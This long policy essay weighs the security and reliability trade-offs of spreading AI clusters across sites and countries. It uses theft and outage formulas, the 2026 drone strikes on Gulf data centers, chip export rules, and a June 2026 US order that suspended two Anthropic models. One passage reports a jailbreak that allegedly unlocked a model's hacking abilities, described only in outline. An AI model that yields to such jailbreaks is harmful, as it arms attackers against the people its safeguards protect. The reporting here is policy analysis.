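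AI clusters also use the same chips, mostly of American design, and the same software to control them. Each chip needs a driver, a program that connects it to the operating system and typically runs with high privileges. A flaw in a widely used driver could give an intruder full control at many sites at once. Most large clusters also run the Linux operating system. In April 2026 the operators of Helix, a German research supercomputer, disabled all its login computers because of a Linux vulnerability, according to Heidelberg University's *HPC not available due to linux security vulnerability*. Any other center running the same version of Linux was also vulnerable that day.

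"Common-cause failure" is often used loosely for two different things. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) separates cascades, in which one part damages the next, from failures in which something outside damages several parts. The stolen keys caused a cascade. The Linux flaw was an outside cause, like the volcanic ash that stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, an example in *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009). Separate logins for each site stop a cascade, but they don't protect against a flaw that every site already has, which requires sites that differ in the part that fails. Different hardware didn't protect the supercomputers in 2020 because the weakness was in the accounts.

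### The chance of at least one theft

If *N* independent sites hold the same weights and each has a chance *p* of losing them in a year, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Over *T* years the exponent becomes *N* × *T*. If *p* is 2%, one site has about a 10% chance of a theft over five years, and five sites have about a 40% chance. The 2% is again invented, and the real figure depends on which class of attacker wants the weights. For five sites to have the same total risk as one, each site's yearly chance would have to fall from 2% to about 0.4%.

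Sites are rarely equally secure, and the weakest can account for most of the risk. If four sites each have a 1% chance of a breach in a given year and a fifth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one breach that year is 13.5%. Eliminating the risk at the four better sites would lower that only to 10%, while removing the weak site would lower it to 3.9%. A developer should therefore spend its security budget on the worst site first, or decline to put a copy there.

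If one flaw can open several sites at once, the chance of at least one theft for a given *p* is lower than the formula gives, because a thief needs only one copy. If five sites were only ever breached together, they would be no riskier than one. But links between sites usually raise *p* as well. In 2020 a center's security depended on the habits of researchers and administrators elsewhere, including at places that held nothing valuable. A small site without any weights can add to the risk if its staff have logins that work at a site that has them.

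The formula applies to copies of one model. If each site belongs to a different developer, a single theft takes only that developer's weights, but a cascade does much more damage because the thief gets different weights at each site.

### The chance that every backup fails

Keeping weights secret requires every site to be secure, while a service may keep running with only one site up. If each of *N* sites is down with probability *q*, and the outages are independent, all are down with probability *q*ᴺ. With *q* at 5%, five sites would all be down for about ten seconds a year.

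Now suppose that a share *s* of each site's outages comes from causes that hit every site at once. The chance that all are down becomes roughly

*s* × *q* + ((1 − *s*) × *q*)ᴺ.

The first term doesn't shrink as the number of sites, *N*, grows. If a tenth of outages are shared, it stays at 0.5%, or about 44 hours a year.

| Sites | At least one theft in five years (*p* = 2%) | All down, independent outages (*q* = 5%) | All down, a tenth of outages shared |
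|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 40% | 0.00003% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 64% | Almost zero | 0.50% |

On these numbers, the second site is a very useful backup. The third reduces the chance of a total outage by a further 0.2 percentage points but raises the five-year chance of theft by about 8 percentage points. Whether the third site is worth adding depends on how much worse a theft would be than a day without service.

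The 2020 break-ins suggest that a tenth may be too low. All five centers in the earlier table were closed to users at the same time for about a week in mid-May, whereas independent closures would overlap for ten seconds a year. The table lists these centers because the attack hit them, so the comparison overstates how closely such sites are tied in general. ARCHER's record gives another rough check. Simpson and colleagues list three power failures in June 2020 that lasted 87 hours in all, or 4% of that quarter. The security closure lasted almost three times as long. A shared cause therefore accounted for most of ARCHER's downtime that quarter, although an ordinary quarter would have had no such attack.

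Both outage formulas also assume that one surviving site can do all the work, which requires spare capacity. ARCHER was 88% busy in the first quarter of 2020. If a group of equal machines were all that busy, there would have to be at least nine for the rest to absorb the work of one that failed. If five equal AI clusters were each 80% busy, any four could just carry the full load. If each were down 5% of the time, independently of the others, fewer than four would be running about 2.3% of the time. That is better than the 5% for a single site, but it amounts to about eight days a year rather than ten seconds.

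Brooker (2019), a software engineer, lists conditions under which redundancy improves availability. One is that the system can run in a reduced form, for example by serving hospitals first and dropping less urgent users. Another is that operators can reliably tell healthy parts from unhealthy ones. In May 2020 many operators could not, so the Swedish center closed a machine that turned out not to have been compromised.

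The owner also has to agree to share. A government with a working cluster may be short of chips itself in a crisis, and its neighbors have no claim on spare ones unless they negotiated it beforehand. Preparing to share quickly usually means giving foreign users accounts, running the same software and holding the same weights in advance, and a failure or theft could spread through those links. A completely separate backup would be safer but slower to take over.

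### Sagan's case against more guards

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

The first is common-cause failure. An extra aircraft engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. In his example, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine also had a 10% chance of failing on a flight (an unrealistically high figure, used for illustration), a plane with one engine would crash 10% of the time, one with two engines 8.2%, and one with three 11.5%. Similarly, each extra guard could be an insider who helps attackers defeat all the others. Weight theft is like the engine fire,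 because a theft at one site exposes the model held at every other site.

Sagan's second reason is shirking. People, unlike engines, may pay less attention when they know that someone else is also on watch. At a national cluster, the host and the developer might each assume that the other is reading the logs. The 2020 attack provides little evidence for this effect. Davenport complains that British centers kept information to themselves, but he doesn't suggest that they relaxed because others were on guard.

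His third reason is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take more risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. Managers approved the launch in unusual cold partly because each joint in the booster rockets had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. The cold stiffened both seals. Similarly, a government with a backup cluster could move essential services onto AI faster than it otherwise would, then lose both sites to the same flaw.

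In a reply in the same journal, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) agrees that guards affect one another's performance and adds that hurried hiring can weaken background checks. But he objects that Sagan's results depend on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at about 84%, and useless with six. Bunn instead assumes that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force then reaches about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. There was no public data to show which assumption was closer to reality.

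Bunn also points out that a larger force can require two people for every critical task and can more easily survive one traitor. This is a good argument for a larger security team at one data center, but a much weaker one for more data centers, because a new site adds no guards to the old ones and may compete with them for experienced staff. A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk had already extended Sagan's argument from guards to sites, warning that Pakistan could make its nuclear weapons less secure by setting up a second arsenal outside its normal depots.

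Later work disagreed about how far to generalize. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a guard force and found that insiders could make hiring more guards backfire, and that shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause the backfire. The insider result depends on the number of guards growing while the ability to supervise them stays fixed. This fairly describes American laboratories after 2001, where inspectors fell far behind, but a government can also hire more supervisors.

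Yellman thinks that Sagan overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, argue that redundancy's value depends on how common shared failures are, and that engineers should focus on reducing those. The backup formula supports this. A second site cuts the chance of a total outage from 5% to 0.7% if a tenth of outages are shared, but only to about 2.6% if half are. Their argument is about reliability, though, and reducing shared outages doesn't remove the extra copy of the weights at the second site.

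In CISAC's *Insider Threats 170519 Podcast* (2017), Sagan said that the exchange with Bunn had made both of them realize how little good empirical work existed on insiders. They went on to produce a book on the subject together. Bunn had originally suggested learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. Similar exercises at AI clusters could replace the invented 2% with an estimate, at least for attackers whom testers can imitate.

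## AI campuses in the Gulf and the drone strikes of March 2026

Data centers can also fail together because they are in the same war zone. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). By the next morning, a third data center, in Bahrain, had lost power after a nearby drone strike. Ten months earlier, the United States had agreed to help the UAE and Saudi Arabia build large AI campuses, including one meant to be the largest outside America.

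### The agreements of May 2025

The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it and will operate it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers may use the computing power, and the two governments promised to tighten checks on customers. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). CNAS puts the planned imports at 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

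The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42 (2025) announced that it is building the cluster for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. For comparison, Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites an estimate of 751 megawatts for the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

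Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A contract with G42, the operator, therefore offers a developer little extra protection against the state.

The Saudi agreement is a collection of deals between companies, worth more than $80 billion in investment in both directions, according to CNAS. HUMAIN, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, is responsible for most of the building. It develops an Arabic model called Allam (Arab News, *From launch to IPO*, 2026) and also builds data centers for other developers. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42* reports that Elon Musk's xAI is to be the first customer of a data center with about 500 megawatts of capacity. HUMAIN therefore adds to two risks, one from developing its own models and the other from hosting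 copies of other companies' models.

### Construction by late 2026

Far less AI campus capacity exists in the Gulf than the announcements suggest. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are 4% of the planned campus, and in mid-November 2026, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described them as due that year.

In Saudi Arabia, a joint venture of HUMAIN, Cisco and the chip designer AMD had AMD chips serving customers by September. It plans to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach up to a gigawatt in total by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that HUMAIN has also started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. HUMAIN's plans far exceed its chip purchases, as two loans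 it signed in November show. One pays for chips that need about 25 megawatts, and the other for grid connections that could supply up to a gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

No public announcement confirms that any of these sites holds the weights of a closed frontier model. OpenAI and xAI will have to store their models' weights at any site that serves those models, but outsiders may not find out when that happens. In October HUMAIN announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia-based capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

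### From a worldwide rule to a list of approved buyers

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to govern such sites with a single worldwide rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips with few limits. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. All other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips each through 2027, with more for data center operators that met security standards. Four months later the UAE was promised 500,000 newer and faster chips a year, ten times that cap.

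The framework also put a new export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It exempted open-weight models and set security conditions for storing advanced models in riskier countries, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The rule also directed cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted to train a model above the threshold, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

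On May 13, 2025, two days before the unveiling in Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), announced that it would not enforce the framework. BIS promised a replacement, but in July 2026 its head told Congress that the administration no longer planned one, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The control on weights lapsed along with the caps, and the public terms for the Gulf since then have covered chips.

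The first large approvals came in November 2025, when G42 and HUMAIN were each allowed to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not specify the requirements. The Middle East Institute's January 2026 memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, raised the idea of making them public. Until they are public, outsiders cannot tell which of RAND's security levels, if any, the sites have to reach.

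Even 35,000 chips would let either company train a model whose weights the framework would have controlled. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, together they perform 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per second and reach the framework's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. The leading models of 2026 probably took considerably more computation, so the approval alone does not make either company a frontier developer.

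A July 2026 rule lets three groups in the UAE receive AI chips without case-by-case licenses. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them as government agencies, including the armed forces; two Emirati AI companies; and certain American companies with their local subsidiaries. Other buyers in the UAE still need a license. To stay on the list, the two Emirati companies must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. This requirement is presumably meant to bring them under American law wherever they operate, but Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means.

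The inclusion of government agencies on the list matters more for proliferation, because a ministry or an army with its own chips can train models or run open-weight ones without involving an American company. Under the May 2025 plan, American companies would use the chips in Abu Dhabi, which would add copies of existing models. BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's improved export controls and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran.

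### Keeping track of the chips

Chip diversion is when chips, or access to them, reach someone the exporting country meant to exclude. Diverted chips can run stolen model weights. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China suggests that written promises alone do little to prevent diversion.

Physical smuggling is the easier form to check. Counting works better for chips than for vials of germs, because nobody can regrow a missing chip. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 1% of a site's 35,000 chips are missing, an inspector who checks the serial numbers at 300 random positions has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one gap. Brookings notes that someone could carry off an H100 or H200, whereas the Cerebras WSE-3, a processor the size of a dinner plate, is much harder to steal.

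This works only if inspectors can enter when they choose and have a reliable list of what should be there. BIS has export control staff in the UAE who work with the local authorities. But it also expects the July rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year, each of which would have let it ask who would receive the goods. Approved buyers are still subject to the general ban on passing chips to forbidden users, but BIS can enforce that ban only if it learns of a violation.

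Renting is harder to police because the chips never leave the data center. A Chinese company could use a Gulf data center through a subsidiary or a reseller, and an inspector would find no chips missing. Detecting this requires knowing who the customers are and roughly what they are computing. The UAE agreement includes a promise to identify customers. The November 2026 rule on cloud customers, which led Nvidia to halt shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, shows that the US government was still working out how to enforce customer identification elsewhere.

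### The strikes and the damage

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On the afternoon of March 1, objects hit an Amazon data center in the UAE and started a fire. The fire department then cut the power, including the backup generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

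Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centers into regions. Each region has several availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, so that one can take over if another fails. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. The third kept working, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two. In Bahrain, the first power loss came about 17 hours after the first strike in the UAE and affected one zone. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, lists structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting. Storage, databases, rented servers and the console that customers use to manage them all failed or slowed down.

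*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports outages for customers of Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, and for users of two payment platforms and Careem, an app for rides and food delivery.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time grew steadily worse:

| Date in 2026 | AWS's assessment |
|---|---|
| March 2 | Bahrain needs at least a day |
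| March 3 | Recovery in both countries will be prolonged, and customers should consider moving out of the region |
| April 30 | The UAE region needs several months |
| September 15 | Data held only in one UAE zone, or only in Bahrain, can't be restored |

In late April, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). By September AWS was replacing equipment and had given no date for reopening. Pingoru's log lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21, although the region had evidently not recovered by then.

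Outages this long change the value of a backup. If one strike in ten years shuts a site down for six months, the site is down 5% of the time from that cause alone. AWS also had to work with local authorities and make sure the buildings were safe for its staff, which slowed repairs.

### Who recovered

AWS said in September that most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS gave no figures and has an interest in reassuring customers, but its claim fits how the system works. A company could restart in Frankfurt if it had a copy of its data there, but not if its only copy was in Bahrain.

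Backups failed when they were stored too close to the original data. On March 2, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to use either the unaffected zones there or another region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that damage later spread to several of the Bahrain zones and exceeded what the design could withstand. Later attacks probably caused this, since Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes several strikes on the sites during the war. A customer who moved to another zone in Bahrain could therefore lose everything a few weeks later. Using Bahrain and the UAE to back each other up would not have been much safer, because the war disabled data centers in both countries within a day, even though their power grids are separate.

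Banks, hospitals and government agencies in the Gulf often have to keep their data inside the country. Christian describes these customers as trapped, because they could not legally move to a working region and had to wait. Keeping data under national law is one of the main reasons governments give for building national clusters, and here it made the loss of service worse. Christian expects that governments may have to permit foreign backups.

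The strikes support having sites in more places, if they are far apart and the law lets customers move between them. They don't show that each government needs to own a site, because the customers who recovered did so on a single American company's worldwide network.

AI services would be harder to move than bank accounts. A copy of the weights can be sent abroad quickly, but running them requires suitable chips, and the surviving sites may have none to spare. Foreign users can also lose access to an undamaged cluster if its cables are cut. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that 17 submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data between Europe, Asia and Africa. With Iran closing the Strait of Hormuz and the Houthis threatening the Red Sea, both cable routes out of the region were in conflict zones. A Gulf cluster would therefore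 be a poor backup for Europe during such a conflict, when Europe might need one.

### Why Iran chose these targets

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes and gave Amazon's support for the American military as the reason. Fars, an Iranian news agency, said the Guards had picked the Bahrain site to expose the role of such centers in the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to Kahn, the American military does run some of its work on AWS, including its use of Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and nobody has established whether military work ran in Bahrain or whether the strikes interrupted any.

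Iran may also have come up with the motive after the strikes. AWS said that a drone had struck near its Bahrain building, and Help Net Security attributes the damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down. If so, the building may not have been the target. The direct hits on two sites in the UAE are better evidence of intent, and analysts believe these were the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in a war.

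About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among possible targets in the Gulf. In April its armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map that they said showed where it was being built. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. Iran had not carried out the threat against Stargate.

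A national cluster can therefore become a target because of who else uses it. The UAE wants Stargate partly to supply its own ministries and businesses, but Iran threatened it as an American asset. An all-Emirati site might have drawn less attention, though Iran also fired at Gulf airports and oil facilities that had no American tenants. Keeping military customers out of the buildings that serve hospitals and banks would remove one reason to attack them, but this is difficult because the Pentagon uses the same commercial cloud as other customers.

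### Spreading out the Abu Dhabi campus

Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that Emirati officials had responded by revising their plans. Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would go ahead near the air base with some added protection. Officials were also considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and the details were under continuous review.

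Spreading the chips across more sites limits what one drone can destroy, but all of the UAE is within range of Iran. It also makes theft harder to prevent, because each added site that serves OpenAI's models holds another copy of the weights. Moving a single site underground protects the chips without adding a copy.

Building underground is slower and more expensive. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers and so has an interest in the subject, told Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, that an underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as one above ground. It also takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three. He put a shell the size of a city block at about $200 million, which is small next to the $30 billion for Stargate UAE. The delay may matter more than the price,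 because leading chips are soon surpassed. An underground data center also needs to release heat outside, where a drone can reach the cooling equipment.

Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection is to keep copies in different regions. This is plainly right for a bank's records but matters less for model weights, because the developer already has the originals at home. If a drone destroys a cluster in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI loses chips and its users lose service, but the model survives. A thief would take the model and leave the service running. A developer could therefore erase the weights from a threatened site without losing the model, provided it decided in advance when to do so and could still reach the machines.

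Jones also quotes an argument that the Gulf's data centers are no more fragile than its oil refineries and desalination plants, which its governments have long defended against missiles. On this view, AI sites only need to be covered by the same air defenses. But interceptors are limited, so covering a new site either takes some from existing sites or makes the defenses more expensive. Brookings also doubts that hardening and air defense can reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones or protect a site's power supply.

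### Brookings' four risks and the case for partnership

An August 2026 Brookings paper divides the dangers of building frontier data centers abroad into four kinds. Intruders or insiders may steal weights, sabotage equipment or gain hidden access to a model. A host government may use its own laws to demand data or change how a site operates. The United States may become dependent on sites it can't quickly replace, which would give the host leverage in a dispute. Finally, an enemy may attack the buildings, and no agreement with the host can remove that danger.

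Each new host country adds another legal system, and each new copy of a model makes theft more likely. But spreading clusters across more countries reduces dependence on any one host, because none holds a large share, and limits the damage one regional war can do. Concentrating five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi keeps the number of host countries low but gives up both benefits.

Funding makes AI companies more dependent on their Gulf hosts. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company that needs its host's capital can't easily threaten to remove its model weights over a security dispute. But the UAE also depends on the United States, because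 it can't replace American chips.

Brookings recommends that governments decide which kinds of AI work can go to which countries and on what terms, and it doesn't conclude that foreign hosting is unacceptable. Inference benefits from being close to users, while training can happen almost anywhere, so there is less reason to send training abroad. The paper is the first of a series and doesn't estimate how likely any of the risks is. Google, which builds data centers abroad, helps fund the project through its charitable arm.

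CNAS argued a year earlier that refusing to build abroad is also dangerous. Countries with capital and cheap energy want AI computing power and will look for another supplier if Washington turns them down. China could eventually become that supplier, and its companies would then shape how those countries use AI. CNAS therefore wants the United States to provide partners with secure data centers while keeping the most advanced training at home and among its closest allies. It also recommends giving partners access to useful AI applications, so that fewer feel they need their own frontier clusters.

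The argument that China would supply the UAE if America refused is stronger for the future than for 2025. China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and too few advanced chips for its own companies, so it could hardly have offered the UAE 500,000 comparable chips a year. An American refusal would more likely have meant a smaller or later campus than a Chinese one. But the UAE gave up its AI ties with China to get the American deal, and it might have kept them otherwise. Chinese engineers and equipment inside G42's data centers would be a serious problem for any American developer that later put its model weights there.

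CNAS's proposed division of labor is also hard to reconcile with what the two governments agreed. It recommends supplying partners with computing power below the frontier, but a one-gigawatt cluster is large enough to train a frontier model. Whether the cluster is limited to inference depends on the contract with OpenAI, the license conditions that Commerce has not published, and any monitoring of how the chips are used.

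## The June 2026 export order that cut off Claude Fable and Mythos

A government can lose access to an AI service even if its data centers are undamaged. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before letting any foreign person use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide, and users abroad did not get Fable back until July 1.

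Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public only days earlier, with safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards so that vetted organizations can use it for cyber defense.

### Nineteen days

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order. In it, he asked developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before other partners and said the order did not create any mandatory licensing, as the Internet Governance Project (2026) points out.

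The June 12 letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports. It covered all foreign persons worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

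The reported trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found one in Fable and reported it to the company. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with senior officials, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Press reports said the jailbreak unlocked Fable's full hacking ability, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes this. It says the method amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

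Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it days before its release, and the order did not cover OpenAI's comparable models. Anthropic was also in litigation with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Officials said the order was unrelated to that dispute, though the defense secretary publicly linked the two. The motive hardly matters to a foreign government, which had no say in either dispute.

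On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos. According to *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026), more than 100 American companies and institutions were to regain access, and the administration did not explain how it chose them. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) noted that OpenAI gave a new model a limited release the same day.

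The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic (2026) says that by then it had trained a new filter that blocks the behavior Amazon had reported and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

### Who lost access

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model, but no public count shows how many of them were abroad or relied on it. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, report that banks, law firms and government offices had been rushing to adopt the software. Companies that used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because Anthropic itself had to comply with the order. Some had built the models into their daily work and had to stop mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

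Foreign institutions had started using these models to protect themselves. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to test for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). The European Commission had only recently gained access to the latest models. The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). The June 26 exemptions went to American organizations, so allied governments had to wait until the controls ended.

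The June order is the strongest recent argument for national capacity. After the drone strikes in the Gulf, an Amazon customer could restart in Frankfurt from a backup. Moving to another region did not help in June, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. This was a common-cause failure, and a hundred more sites serving Fable would have shut down too. The shutdown lasted about 19 days, or 5% of a year. It came without published criteria or notice, and in most cases customers had no contractual remedy.

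The practical harm was probably modest, though, because most customers had used Fable for only a few days and could go back to an older Claude model or switch to OpenAI. Still, they lost the best available tool when attackers might have had something nearly as good. A longer order covering every American developer would do far more damage, and such an order is easier to imagine after June.

### What a domestic cluster would have changed

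European politicians and economists concluded that Europe needs its own technology. Four days after the order, France's prime minister announced that the civil service would use a tool based on models from the French developer Mistral. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, called for more data centers, chip factories and energy infrastructure in Europe. But Europeans had lost access to models, not data centers, so more infrastructure would have helped only if they had other models to run on it.

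The order would still have applied to a copy of Fable on a server in Lyon, because it required a license for exports, for re-exports from one foreign country to another, and for transfers within a foreign country. It was legally weakest on remote access. Three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had treated foreign use of American cloud software as something other than an export, and Congress was still debating a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Sending the weights abroad is much closer to an ordinary export, so a country that hosts an American model at home could be on weaker legal ground than one that uses it over the internet.

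A host government that ignored American law could keep the copy running only if it could get past the developer's encryption. Better protection against theft by the host therefore makes it easier for the developer to shut down a foreign site remotely when the US government orders it to.

If the cluster had instead run an open-weight model or one from a national developer, the June order would not have affected it, though other American measures could.

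| What the domestic site runs | Effect of the June order | Remaining American leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fable or Mythos, under any operator | Service stops | Complete |
| Another country's open-weight model, with an American operator | None | Pressure on the operator, which is under American law |
| The same model, with a domestic operator and American chips | None | Limits on new chips, spare parts and software updates |

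The leverage in the bottom row works slowly because installed chips keep running. Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* similarly says that downloadable weights remove one dependency, but that hardware, cloud services and updates are hard to replace during a cutoff. To survive a short crisis, a country needs a domestic operator more than domestic chips, and it can arrange an operator much sooner.

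In June, the most capable open-weight substitutes were well behind Mythos at hacking tasks. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that narrowed the gap, came out a month later. Woodward and Rogoyski think a weaker model is still good enough for a lot of defensive work, such as sorting logs, deciding which flaws to patch first and reviewing code. But a defender using one would not match an attacker with a better model. Defenders also need enough hardware to run a substitute, and Kimi K3's developer recommends linking at least 64 chips.

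### The price of a frontier model

A country that wants a substitute as good as Fable would have to train one. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects cost estimates for OpenAI's models up to early 2025, and Woodward and Rogoyski give rougher estimates for later years.

| Model | Estimated cost of training |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | $4 million to $5 million |
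| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 million to $100 million |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | About $500 million |
| Leading models of 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Leading models of late 2027 (projected) | $1 billion to $3 billion |

Most rich countries could afford to spend a billion dollars on a model once, but the model would soon be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run, counting energy and a share of the price of the chips, has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A state that spent $1 billion on a model in 2027 and trained a new one each year would spend about $23 billion in total by 2030 at the slower rate and about $60 billion at the faster one. The higher figure could be an overestimate, because growth may slow as electricity and capital run short. But neither figure includes the cost of researchers, which Woodward and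 Rogoyski put at a quarter to half of development costs.

The state also needs a cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one with 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, and that a one-gigawatt data center costs nearly $40 billion. Some of these figures come from a consultancy and the growth rates come from older trend data, so they are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

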